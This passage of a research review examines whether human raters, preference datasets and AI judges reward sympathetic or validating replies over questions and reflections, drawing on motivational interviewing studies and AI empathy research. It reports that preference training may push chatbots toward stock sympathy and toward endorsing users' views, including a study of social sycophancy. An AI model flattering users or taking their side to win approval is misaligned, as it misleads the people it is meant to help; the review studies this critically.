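Plain percentages of agreement can mislead for the same reason. In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), three people rated 150 reflections written by GPT-4. Each pair of raters agreed on 80% to 88% of the scores, and 88% of the reflections were rated acceptable. But two raters who each passed 88% of reflections at random would agree about 79% of the time. If the published agreement figures are for pass-or-fail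 decisions, the lowest is hardly better than chance. They are more impressive if they are for the full four-point scale.

Language models now do some of this coding. Zhu and colleagues cite several projects that have automated the MISC or MITI with some success. Gueorguieva and colleagues had people label 593 replies, then used a language model to label nearly 4,000 others. Chi and colleagues used two language models to score about 9,000 replies, and both agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. Other schemes may not produce the same result. Questions are easy for a model to find, but judging whether a complex reflection is accurate requires understanding what the client meant.

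Chi and colleagues also tested people without clinical training. By majority vote, these lay raters caught only 60% of the replies in which both trained raters had found endorsement, and they correctly judged 86% of the other replies to be free of it. If 30 of 100 replies contained endorsement, the lay raters would miss 12 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. Many of the people whose preferences train chatbots have no clinical training either, so they may not notice when a reply takes the user's side against the friends.

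### From codes to a test

Once trained coders have labelled a set of conversations, researchers can compare what raters reward with what helps. They fit two regressions, which estimate how much an outcome changes with one more instance of a behaviour while the other behaviours stay the same:

rating = a₀ + a₁ × sympathy + a₂ × questions + a₃ × reflections + a₄ × advice + controls

benefit = b₀ + b₁ × sympathy + b₂ × questions + b₃ × reflections + b₄ × advice + controls

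The benefit might be the person's mood a week later, or whether they made up with their friends. The numbers below are invented and in standard deviations, a common unit for outcomes measured on different scales.

| One more of these | Change in rating | Change in later benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of sympathy | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Question | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Reflection | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Piece of advice | +0.20 | +0.05 |

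With these numbers, a helper who offers two expressions of sympathy and a piece of advice gains 0.80 in ratings and 0.15 in benefit. A helper who offers one expression of sympathy, a reflection and a question gains 0.30 in ratings and 0.45 in benefit. Raters would prefer the first helper even though the second would do the person more good. But if questions had low coefficients in both columns, raters would be right to mark them down.

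For preference pairs, the rating regression becomes a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the preferred reply from the difference in coded behaviours. Its coefficients are on a different scale from those for benefit, so researchers would compare their signs and relative sizes. They would also need to test the difference between the two sets directly. Finding that questions significantly improve benefit but have no significant effect on ratings doesn't prove that the effects differ.

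Several confounds could create or hide a gap. Longer replies can contain more of everything, and raters may simply prefer them, so the analysis should control for word count. Helpers probably express more sympathy to people in greater distress. Sympathy will then look more useful than it is if those people tend to recover anyway, or useless if their problems last longer. Measuring distress before the conversation would help account for this.

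Researchers should record where in the conversation each behaviour occurs, because a question can shape only the advice that comes after it. They should not control for what the user reveals in answer to a question, because those answers are how the question is supposed to help. Ratings often cover a single reply, while benefit depends on the whole conversation, so a fair comparison would add up the behaviours over whole conversations in both regressions. Reflections may also look less important than they are if coders miss many of them but few questions.

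Experiments can avoid much of this by changing what the helper says. Kumar and colleagues describe one from their own project, in which separate groups of smokers talked to four versions of a chatbot that all asked the same five questions about smoking. One version answered each reply with "thank you", and the others used an older language model, GPT-2, to generate reflections. A week later, confidence about quitting had risen in every group, with no significant differences between them. But smokers rated the most developed reflecting version as significantly more empathic than the one that only thanked them, and readiness to quit rose significantly only with that reflecting version. It also asked extra follow-up questions, so the experiment can't show whether the questions or the reflections made the difference.

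## What helps in counselling, and what clients rate highly

Since the early 2000s, researchers have used coding schemes from motivational interviewing to find out which parts of a counsellor's talk help clients. In the theory they test, the counsellor's remarks lead clients to say more in favour of changing and less in favour of staying the same, and this talk predicts whether they change. Most of the clients drank heavily or used other drugs, so their problems differ a good deal from a falling-out with friends at work. But these studies count questions and reflections in real conversations and then check how people are doing weeks or months later, which is the kind of comparison needed to support a claim about benefit.

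### From the counsellor's remarks to the client's behaviour

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. The average session lasted 42 minutes, and three-quarters of the groups were people who had not sought treatment. The researchers reported each step as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The outcome was usually an amount of risky behaviour, such as drinking, so a negative correlation with outcome is favourable.

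MI-consistent remarks are chiefly open questions, reflections and affirmations, while MI-inconsistent ones include confrontations and warnings.

| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MI-consistent remarks and change talk | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent remarks and sustain talk | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent remarks and sustain talk | 0.16 |
| MI-consistent share of remarks and change talk's share of client talk | 0.11 |
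| Complex share of reflections and change talk's share | 0.05 |
| Ratio of reflections to questions and change talk's share | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Change talk and later risky behaviour | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Sustain talk and later risky behaviour | 0.19 |
| Change talk's share and later risky behaviour | −0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy and later risky behaviour | −0.04 (not significant) |

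Counsellors who made more MI-consistent remarks heard more change talk but also more sustain talk, partly because longer sessions have room for more of all three. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 studies with 1,004 participants. MI-consistent remarks and change talk correlated at 0.52 in the studies that compared session totals, but at only 0.09 in those that looked at what the client said straight after each remark. The lower figure is close to the 0.11 that the later meta-analysis found for shares, which don't depend on session length. So counsellors seem to influence what clients talk about, but much less than the session totals suggest.

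The ratio of reflections to questions had no clear relationship with the balance of the client's talk, although in the MITI, two reflections per question is a mark of good practice. A larger share of complex reflections was associated with a better balance, but the correlation was tiny.

In both meta-analyses, clients who argued more for staying the same (sustain talk) did worse later, while how much they argued for change (change talk) did not predict outcome by itself. Change talk as a share of the two did predict outcome, but that share also depends on the amount of sustain talk. Even sustain talk, with a correlation of 0.19, accounts for less than 4% of the differences in outcome between clients.

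The MI-consistent share of counsellors' remarks correlates with change talk's share at 0.11, and change talk's share correlates with later behaviour at −0.16. If these two steps formed a simple chain, the effect of a counsellor's choice of remarks on later behaviour would be the product of the two, about −0.02, which is too small to notice in practice. Counsellors may also help in ways that don't pass through change talk, and Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be going on in sessions than the theory describes.

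None of these correlations shows what caused what. A client who is deeply attached to drinking will probably defend it in the session and go on drinking afterwards, whoever the counsellor is. Counsellors also react to clients. If a client insists that nothing is wrong, the counsellor may start warning them, and the warnings will then correlate with sustain talk even though they didn't cause it.

### What clients say next

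Researchers can reduce the problem a little with sequential analysis, which compares what clients say right after each kind of therapist remark with what chance would predict. Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*. They studied sessions that eight therapists ran with 92 American college students, who each had to attend a counselling session after an alcohol-related incident.

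Open questions and both kinds of reflection made change talk and sustain talk more likely. Closed questions and giving information made both less likely, and students tended to respond to them with talk unrelated to changing their drinking. Simple reflections worked as well as complex ones, so repeating or rephrasing what someone has said may be enough to keep them on the subject. However, each session included an exercise on the pros and cons of drinking, so some of the open questions were direct requests for sustain talk.

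Only affirmations were associated with both more change talk and less sustain talk. Change talk followed 40% of affirmations and sustain talk followed 5%. As a rough comparison, change talk made up 36% of everything the students said and sustain talk 15%, so the difference was larger for sustain talk. Apodaca and colleagues suggest that an affirmation often acknowledges something the client has already said or done in favour of changing. If so, the client may have been ready to say more without the affirmation.

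This study has no result for sympathetic remarks, which matter most for the worry about chatbots. The team left these remarks, coded as "support", out of the analysis because the coders agreed so poorly about what counted (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). The therapists also offered support only about three times a session, compared with 52 questions and 54 reflections.

That study did not code what each question or reflection was about. "What worries you about your drinking?" and "What do you enjoy about drinking?" are both open questions, but they invite opposite answers. Two later studies separated these two kinds of question.

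*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020) analysed 66 Dutch sessions with 14 people who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had relapsed after stopping their medication. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35 sessions with four people in treatment for alcohol or cannabis problems. The table gives the percentage of each kind of remark that was followed immediately by change talk or sustain talk.

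| Counsellor's remark | Medication: change talk | Medication: sustain talk | Alcohol or cannabis: change talk | Alcohol or cannabis: sustain talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about changing | 69% | 4% | 52% | 5% |
| Question about staying the same | 8% | 58% | 15% | 46% |
| Question about both | 36% | 19% | 31% | 16% |
| Question about neither | 2% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Reflection of change talk | 74% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
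| Reflection of sustain talk | 5% | 67% | 7% | 31% |
| Reflection of neither | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Affirmation, support and similar remarks | 6% | 4% | 11% | 3% |

Clients mostly talked about whatever the counsellor had just raised. The subject of a remark affected what they said far more than whether it was a question or a reflection. This helps explain why open questions and reflections drew out both kinds of talk among the students, since the totals combined remarks that invited opposite kinds of talk.

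The high figures for reflections are partly due to timing. A counsellor can reflect change talk only after the client has produced some, and a client who has just given one reason to change might well have given another anyway. This is less of a problem for questions, because they can raise a new subject. In the alcohol and cannabis study, questions about changing drew out change talk more often than reflections of change talk did, but in the medication study reflections did so slightly more often.

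Some of the change talk also revealed very little. Gosens and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which the therapist said the client wanted to stop smoking cannabis, the client answered "Yes", and the coders recorded a statement of desire. Dobber and colleagues describe a therapist asking, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" They considered the resulting change talk too artificial to count as an active part of the treatment. A chatbot could get the same kind of agreement by asking the user with the new job, "You'd feel better if you apologised, wouldn't you?", but a yes would be almost no evidence that an apology fitted the situation.

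The exact percentages can also mislead. Both teams pooled thousands of utterances from a handful of people, so one talkative client could noticeably shift the results. The finding about subject matter is more believable because two quite different groups showed a very similar pattern, but the percentages could easily differ in other groups.

### Why affirmations did well in one study and badly in two

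Dobber and colleagues were surprised that change talk followed affirming and supportive remarks only 6% of the time, compared with 40% for affirmations among the students. Much of the gap could come from how the researchers grouped the remarks and how often clients talked about changing overall.

The student study treated affirmation as its own category. Dobber and colleagues combined it with support, requests for permission, and reminders that the decision was the patient's. Gosens and colleagues used the same combination and added advice given with permission. A client asked "Is it all right if I tell you something?" will probably just say yes, which counts as neutral talk. If affirmations worked well, combining them with such remarks would hide the effect.

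The students also spent far more of their time discussing change. In the alcohol and cannabis study, the expected frequencies imply that about 10% of client replies would be change talk whatever the counsellor said. Change talk followed 11% of affirming and supportive remarks, which is what we would expect if those remarks made no difference. Sustain talk followed 3% of them, compared with an expected figure of about 6%. The two studies agree on this point, since clients in both argued less for staying the same after a kind remark.

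The content of the remark probably matters as well. Dobber and colleagues describe a therapist who told a patient that he was good at adjusting his own medication dose. The patient replied that ten years of experience had made him something of an expert. Another therapist praised a patient's insight during a long summary, and the patient just said "Yes." Only four of 16 attempts to support a patient's confidence in this way visibly had the intended effect. The remark that worked was short and named one specific thing the patient could do, which would be difficult with a stock phrase.

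### What "neutral" leaves out

Neutral talk is a poor result in this research because it doesn't concern the change under discussion, but it may be what someone needs when trying to understand a situation. In the job example, a coder would record the user's answer to "How did they find out?" as neutral talk. That would count against closed questions, even though the answer determines which advice fits.

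About two-thirds of the questions in the alcohol and cannabis study were neutral, and 92% of those led to neutral replies. These replies no doubt included both small talk and information about the client's life, but the codes don't separate the two, so we can't tell from these figures which questions uncovered something useful.

Dobber and colleagues also read the sessions as case studies and did find signs that understanding a patient helps in later sessions. Therapists who learned early how a patient explained their own psychosis and treatment could draw on that explanation later. One patient wanted control over her life and felt more independent without medication, but each psychosis took that control away. Her therapist understood this conflict. By acknowledging her worries about side effects and returning to what had happened when she stopped the medication, the therapist helped her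 conclude that she did need it.

Other therapists missed such openings. When patients said they planned to stop their medication, therapists tended to argue for it rather than accept the patient's view at that point. Information and advice deepened the conversation when they suited the patient or the patient had asked for them. At other times they could undermine the patient's sense of competence, and a few times the patient withdrew. The researchers were interpreting 14 cases and didn't check whether the patients went on to take their medication. Still, they describe the kind of delayed benefit that a rater would have trouble seeing in a single reply.

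### Talk, warmth and later recovery

*Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* (Singla, Hollon and colleagues, 2019) studied 50 patients from each of two programmes in Goa, India, one for harmful drinking and one for depression. The counsellors had no previous experience in mental health care. The researchers scored the counsellor's skill in an early session, the patient's behaviour in a later one, and the outcome three months after enrolment. They scored general skills, such as empathy, warmth and collaboration, separately from the techniques specific to each treatment.

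Among the drinkers, who were all men, better general skills in the first session predicted less sustain talk in the second, which in turn predicted less drinking at three months. Change talk did not predict drinking. The depression programme encouraged patients to take up healthy activities and meet goals between sessions. Better general skills were associated with more of this activity, which was associated with fewer symptoms. Singla and colleagues estimated that, through this route, each extra point on the five-point general skills scale reduced depression scores by 2.6 points on a 27-point scale, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 5.8 points.

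This is some of the better evidence that a warm manner helps people, and the depressed patients are more similar than heavy drinkers to people who write to a chatbot because they are sad. But the study combined warmth and understanding in one score, so the result can't show whether counsellors helped by sounding caring or by understanding the patient's situation. The benefit also came through what patients did afterwards, and the counsellors' skill had no significant direct link with later depression.

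A patient's recovery can't have affected scores measured before it. But a patient who was already inclined to cooperate could have helped the counsellor perform better and then recovered faster. The team also treated the analysis as exploratory and accepted weaker statistical evidence than usual.

Even the basic theory of MI may hold only for some counsellors and clients. Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Under what conditions?*, coded 174 short sessions with 20-year-old Swiss men who drank heavily. Stronger change talk from the men predicted less drinking three months later, but the number of MI-consistent remarks from the counsellor did not predict the strength of that talk. Those remarks predicted stronger change talk, and through it less drinking, only when the counsellor had more experience with MI or the client had more severe alcohol problems. An experienced counsellor may choose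 better moments for the same kinds of remark, which a count would not show.

### Empathy as coders and clients judge it

In the 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation between empathy and outcome was −0.04 when trained coders rated empathy from recordings, mostly of carefully supervised counsellors. Those counsellors averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy, and hardly any of the groups fell below "good". If almost everyone scores well, differences in empathy scores can't explain why some clients do better than others, so the correlation doesn't show that empathy is irrelevant.

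*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Feldstein and Forcehimes that found no link between coded empathy and later drinking among 35 students. The therapists averaged 6.92 out of 7 for empathy, so there was very little variation to compare with drinking. To get a wider range, another research team recruited 18 counsellors, from beginners to experts. Young men whose sessions scored high for acceptance, empathy and the general attitude of motivational interviewing did better than men who had no session, but those whose sessions scored low did not.

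The effects of unhelpful counselling may be easier to detect than those of helpful counselling. In a study of emergency patients, avoiding behaviour inconsistent with motivational interviewing (MI) mattered more than using MI-consistent skills often. Counsellors with weaker skills did well mainly with patients who already talked as if they could change, while better counsellors also helped the rest. Bertholet and colleagues coded 314 sessions from three other studies. They found that most skills did not predict drinking, but confrontation was associated with more drinking in one study.

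Clients' own ratings of empathy looked more promising as a predictor of outcomes. McNally and colleagues asked college students to rate their counsellor after a session about heavy drinking. Adjusting for how much they drank at the start, students who rated their counsellor as more empathic were drinking less six weeks later. Their ratings of how much the counsellor had stressed personal responsibility were not linked to later drinking.

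So a client's rating can contain some information about whether the counselling helped, which is a reason not to dismiss ratings altogether. But the evidence is thin. Only about half of the 73 students in McNally and colleagues' study had the counselling session, and a student who felt hopeful that day might both rate the counsellor generously and cut down on drinking. These students were also rating a whole conversation about their own lives, unlike an annotator who compares two replies to a stranger.

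A high empathy rating also doesn't show what the counsellor did to earn it. Students might have felt understood because the counsellor expressed sympathy, reflected what they said accurately, or asked a question that nobody else had thought to ask. The three sequential studies can't settle this either, because they recorded what clients said after each remark, not what they thought of it. Clients may often have liked the remarks that got them talking, but without ratings we can't check.

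### Experiments that changed the conversation

Experiments avoid many of these problems by giving comparable people different conversations. Researchers have tested an exercise called the decisional balance, in which the counsellor helps the client list the advantages and disadvantages of changing. The exercise is almost entirely exploration, so if exploring someone's situation were enough to help them, it should work well.

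The results that Gaume and colleagues review are discouraging. Collins and Carey assigned 131 students with alcohol problems to a half-hour discussion of pros and cons, a written version of the exercise, or assessment only. The groups did not differ significantly in drinking or alcohol problems two weeks or six months later. In another trial, an ordinary motivational interviewing session improved every measure of drinking at one month compared with assessment only, but a session that included the pros-and-cons exercise did not.

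Two meta-analyses by Carey and colleagues had conflicting results on the exercise. For interventions that included it, the earlier meta-analysis found slightly larger reductions in alcohol problems, while the later one found smaller reductions in the amount people drank.

The sequential studies suggest that the results were poor because asking for the advantages of drinking invites clients to argue for it, and clients who do more of this tend to have worse outcomes. Miller and Rose recommended leaving the exercise out when the aim is to help an undecided person change. But when someone is deciding whether to take a new job, the helper has no preferred answer, so it makes sense to discuss both sides.

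Trials of personalised feedback come closer to the worked example, in which a question helps through the advice that follows. The feedback is information about the student's own drinking, often including how it compares with other people's. Walters and colleagues assigned 279 heavy-drinking students to one of four conditions: feedback on a website, an MI session without feedback, an MI session with feedback, or assessment only. After six months, students who had both the session and the feedback were drinking less than those in every other group, with effect sizes between 0.48 and 0.63, which researchers usually call medium. Neither the session alone nor the feedback alone did better than assessment only.

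A trial with 727 first-year students also found the combination most effective after three months. Two smaller trials, with 54 and 122 students, found no significant advantage for it, though they may have been too small to detect one. All four trials were at American universities, and none varied the number of questions or reflections within a session. In Walters and colleagues' trial, at least, a conversation about the student's drinking helped only when the counsellor also told them something specific.

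## What readers reward in AI-written support

The counselling studies followed clients for weeks or months but rarely asked them to rate individual remarks. Research on AI-written support has thousands of ratings of single replies but little follow-up. Most of these ratings come from people who didn't write the message being answered and won't be affected by the advice. The same is true of many raters in preference training, so these studies are relevant to the claim that raters prefer caring statements to questions.

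### The AI advantage and the effect of a label

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column, researchers usually collect replies from humans and AI to descriptions of people who need support, then ask a separate group how empathic each reply seems. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite the review as finding that all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with an overall advantage of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

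Readers rate AI support higher even when professionals write the human replies. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, found that both users and licensed therapists rated AI answers as more supportive than therapists' written answers, although 74% of participants would rather turn to a human therapist. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people rated support for victims of verbal harassment. AI replies averaged 4.95 for perspective-taking, compared with 4.23 for human experts and 4.11 for non-experts.

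Readers thought the AI replies showed more perspective-taking as well as more warmth. This seems to count against the worry about preference training, but readers may not separate understanding from warmth. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use chatbots for emotional support. The team planned to measure separately how well a chatbot grasps feelings, how far it seems to share them and how human it seems, but the answers were so closely related that they merged all three into one factor. The survey covered general impressions of chatbots, not particular replies, but it suggests that readers may also credit a warm-sounding reply with understanding.

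Ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated AI-written replies as more empathic when a label attributed them to a person (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*). Preference training usually compares two replies from a model, so the label can't directly favour either one. An AI label might reduce the appeal of "I'm so sorry", which suggests that someone is actually sorry, more than the appeal of "How did they find out?", but this is speculation.

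### A template with almost no questions

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied what the highly rated AI replies contain. Their first study used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) each replied to every post, and 27 people with psychology degrees or similar wrote 290 replies. Five hundred raters scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the models' averages ranged from 4.14 to 4.20.

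Three coders labelled phrases in the replies with the ten tactics, from emotional expression to questioning. These are the percentages of each model's replies that used a tactic at least once:

| Tactic | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 100% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Validation | 90.1% | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Advice | 96.0% | 89.1% | 99.0% |
| Questioning | 5.9% | 10.9% | 0.9% |

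The models also tended to use the tactics in the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe this order with a template in which some steps can repeat and others can be skipped. A reply may open with an emotional expression. It then alternates between paraphrasing and validation, perhaps adds encouragement, and moves on to advice and information, with more paraphrasing in between. Further rounds of comfort and advice follow, though a reply can stop before completing them all.

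For the user with the new job, a reply that fits might be: "I'm sorry to hear this. It makes sense that your friends' reaction hurts. You could plan a regular lunch with them, since people often feel left behind when a colleague goes. This is a new chapter for your friendship, not the end of it." As in the worked example, the lunch is good advice only if the friends reacted that way just because they will miss the user.

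The template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies but only 40% of the human replies. In the model replies it matched, it covered 85% to 92% of the tactics. The template has no place for questions, so asking "How did they find out?" before giving the advice would break the match, though asking it after the last round of advice would not.

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the ratings only by writer, not by tactic, so their results don't show whether readers like the template or dislike questions. The higher scores could come from the paraphrasing, the advice, the fluent prose or something else. Of the three models, Llama asked the most questions and had the lowest average rating, while Qwen asked the fewest and had the highest, but those averages differ by only 0.06 points, which is well within the margin of error.

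The AI replies couldn't have settled the matter anyway, because only about 18 of the 303 contained a question. The human replies would be more useful, since people asked questions more often and 60% of their replies didn't fit the template. Comparing ratings of human replies with and without questions would at least rule out the difference between human and AI writing as an explanation.

The instructions may also have affected the results. The human writers had to reply as a close friend and could write as much as they liked, while the models had to reply as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words. The word limit probably doesn't explain the lack of questions, because a question can be as short as "How did they find out?" GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 words, well over the limit, and still rarely asked anything. A likelier reason is that the task called for a single reply to a forum post, with no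 sign that the poster could answer.

Length doesn't explain the models' higher ratings either. Llama's and Qwen's replies scored higher than the human replies despite being shorter, averaging 147 and 166 words compared with 234.

In a second study, newer versions of the three models replied to 1,000 Reddit posts, and the template matched 60% to 83% of their replies. The team also examined the top-voted comment of at least 100 words under each post. The template matched only 6.4% of these comments, while 68% described the commenter's own experience, which none of the models had done in the first study. Reddit readers like some replies that don't match the template, but they weren't choosing between these comments and AI replies.

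*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* likens the AI advantage to the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's guesses tends to be more accurate than most individual guesses. On this view, a model does well because its reply blends what many people would write and leaves out their individual misjudgements. The blending could also leave out good questions, because many people would offer the user sympathy but fewer would think to ask how the friends found out.

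### What lay raters notice

Chi and colleagues tested whether readers notice differences between supportive replies. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

A statistical analysis supported the coding scheme's three groups: *soothe* (comfort), *reframe* (another way to see the situation) and *endorse* (agreement with the user's own view). The table shows how each persona changed the replies, in standard deviations from the default, and how lay raters judged them on scales from 0 to 4.

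| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse | Helpfulness | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | – | 2.73 | 2.77 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 | 2.67 |

Both personas were more soothing than the default, but the friend agreed more with the user's view, while the therapist questioned it more. If the user with the new job had written that their friends were being selfish, the friend persona would have been more likely to agree.

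The 94 lay raters each read one post and its three replies. They judged the personas about equally helpful, and the differences in desirability weren't statistically significant either. These results give no clear sign that raters reward endorsement. A small preference is still possible, because the estimated gap in helpfulness between friend and therapist ranged from 0.08 points in the therapist's favour to 0.27 in the friend's. Heavy optimisation could turn even a small preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

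The same raters caught only 60% of the instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked, even though the researchers asked them to look for it. That figure is based on 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators also found endorsement hard to identify, and their agreement on it was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing.

The lay raters made the opposite mistake with soothing. They caught 86% of the instances both annotators had marked, but they also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both had marked it absent. People seem to see comfort in a supportive reply even where trained readers see none. This fits the idea that raters respond to whatever is easiest to see, but the study had no category for questions, so it can't show whether raters overlook them.

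### More context, and AI judges

Onlookers have more context when they can read the conversation so far, as raters could in the benchmark *HEART* (2026). It contains 300 emotional-support conversations, each with several possible next messages written by people and models. Raters compared two of these messages without knowing who wrote them and chose the one that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. When one message came from a model and the other from a person, raters preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, with the rest tied. Raters could reward questions under this instruction, since a good question continues a conversation, but the win rates compare models with people and don't show whether asking a question made a message more likely to win.

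The same project had language models judge the pairs. The models agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Agreement fell to 61.3% where the human raters had no clear consensus. When the models disagreed with people, the models were more likely to favour warm messages that would fit almost any conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

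This is close to what we would expect if preference training rewarded sounding caring over understanding the user's situation. It is more striking because the AI judges, unlike the human raters, had a rubric that rewarded attention to specific details over generic reassurance and gave a relevant follow-up question as an example of moving the conversation forward. So a rubric that gives credit for questions may not stop an AI judge from leaning towards stock sympathy. But the losing message may have offered more specific comfort or a practical suggestion rather than a question.

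### Likes and replies from people seeking support

Sharma and colleagues have evidence from people who received the support. They trained a classifier on the responses they had coded with EPITOME, then used it on 235,000 mental health exchanges on TalkLife. The person who asked for support could "like" a response, reply to it, or follow the supporter.

Responses with strong empathy got 45% more likes than responses with none, and this pattern held for emotional reactions and interpretations. Responses with strong exploration got 44% fewer likes than those with no exploration, but 47% more replies.

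Suppose that responses without an exploration got 20 likes and 20 replies per 100. Those with a strong exploration would then get about 11 likes and 29 replies. Training a chatbot on the likes would teach it to avoid questions, while training it on the replies would teach it to ask more, even though both kinds of feedback come from the same people about the same responses. A thumbs-up button is much closer to a like than to a reply, so training on it could discourage questions.

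Questions may have received fewer likes for reasons other than dislike. Someone who answers "What happened?" has already responded and may see no need to like the question too. Supporters also choose when to ask. A post that just reads "I can't do this any more" invites questions, and its author may not feel like giving likes. The classifier also sometimes mistook offers such as "Do you want to talk?" for explorations.

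People were also 79% more likely to follow a supporter within a day if the response showed any empathy. A follow might be a better sign of lasting value than a like. However, the figure combines all three mechanisms, and emotional reactions may account for much of the effect because they were more common than explorations on TalkLife.

The supporters don't seem to have learned from the likes. Their emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years, while their explorations stayed about the same. People have many reasons for writing to a stranger and can ignore likes, whereas training a model on likes pushes it toward replies that get more of them.

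### What users value in a live conversation

In *SENSE-7* (2025), people who had held longer conversations with a chatbot explained what made it empathic. Some said that empathy can mean asking a follow-up question instead of answering based on assumptions. One began with a narrow idea of empathy and came to want a chatbot that asked questions, validated or gave advice at the right times. More participants valued an appropriate response than valued having their emotions recognised, and one said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful".

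What people value on reflection may differ from what they would pick when comparing two replies. But these users had seen what happened after a chatbot assumed too much, and people who rate single replies never see that.

Even people rating their own conversations may partly be reporting what they hoped for. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would prefer to talk to an AI or a person, then chatted with one or the other. The AI's advantage came mainly from people who had wanted an AI. But when a language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ significantly between people who got the partner they wanted and people who didn't.

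### Experiments that change what a reply contains

An experiment that varies the content of replies is the most direct way to find out what raters reward. One of the closest studies to this is *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). In it, 968 people each had three conversations in which they were asked to support an AI that played someone with a personal or work problem, such as a bereavement or a lost job. Some received feedback from an AI coach after each conversation.

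People with the AI coach did more than those without coaching to encourage their partner to elaborate, mainly by asking questions (up 0.59 standard deviations). They also validated more (0.47), paraphrased more (0.46) and gave less unsolicited advice (down 0.57). Independent raters then compared pairs of whole conversations and tended to favour the behaviour the coach had encouraged.

This is some evidence that onlookers don't dislike questions in general, since the raters favoured a style of support that includes more of them. But the coaching changed several things at once, so the raters may have been responding to the extra validation or the missing advice instead. They could also read the answers to the questions, unlike raters who see only one reply.

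*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, one with caring statements and one without. By median rating, participants found the version without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying, but the empathic version easier to use. The empathic version expressed empathy in every message, which made its messages longer and may have made it sound less natural. The sample was very small, and someone who wants help with exercise may have less use for sympathy than someone in distress. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that users always reward more empathy.

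Neither experiment adds a single question to an otherwise unchanged reply, though such a test would be fairly simple. Raters could compare a reply to the user with the new job with the same reply plus "How did they find out?" Other raters could compare it with a version that adds a sympathetic sentence of the same length, to check whether they just prefer longer replies. If 55% of raters truly preferred one version, about 800 independent judgments would usually be enough to detect it. Gueorguieva and colleagues' 500 raters scored between four and eight replies each, so a study of that size should be large enough. A second comparison, in which raters also see the user's answer and the advice that followed, would show how much of any penalty for the question comes from judging it too early.

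## What preference data and reward models favour

Several research teams have audited public preference data to see how chosen replies differ from rejected ones. These audits examine the kind of data that chatbots learn from, but they can't isolate the effect of a single question or sympathetic sentence, as an experiment could.

### Validation in replies to requests for advice

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for *social sycophancy*, which means protecting the user's self-image more than the situation warrants. They took 1,445 requests for advice from the data sets PRISM (where people from many countries rated replies to their own messages), UltraFeedback (where GPT-4 rated the replies) and LMSys (from a public chatbot site). They also took 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic's crowdworkers produced. GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user,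 avoided clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem without probing or challenging it.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred replies | Advice: rejected replies | HH-RLHF: preferred replies | HH-RLHF: rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoiding clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and in avoiding guidance were statistically significant in both samples, but small. If the two replies in a pair validated independently of each other, exactly one would validate in about 46% of the advice pairs, and it would win about 55% of those. Replies to the same message are probably more alike than that. If only a quarter of the pairs differed, the validating reply would have to win 60% of them to produce the same gap.

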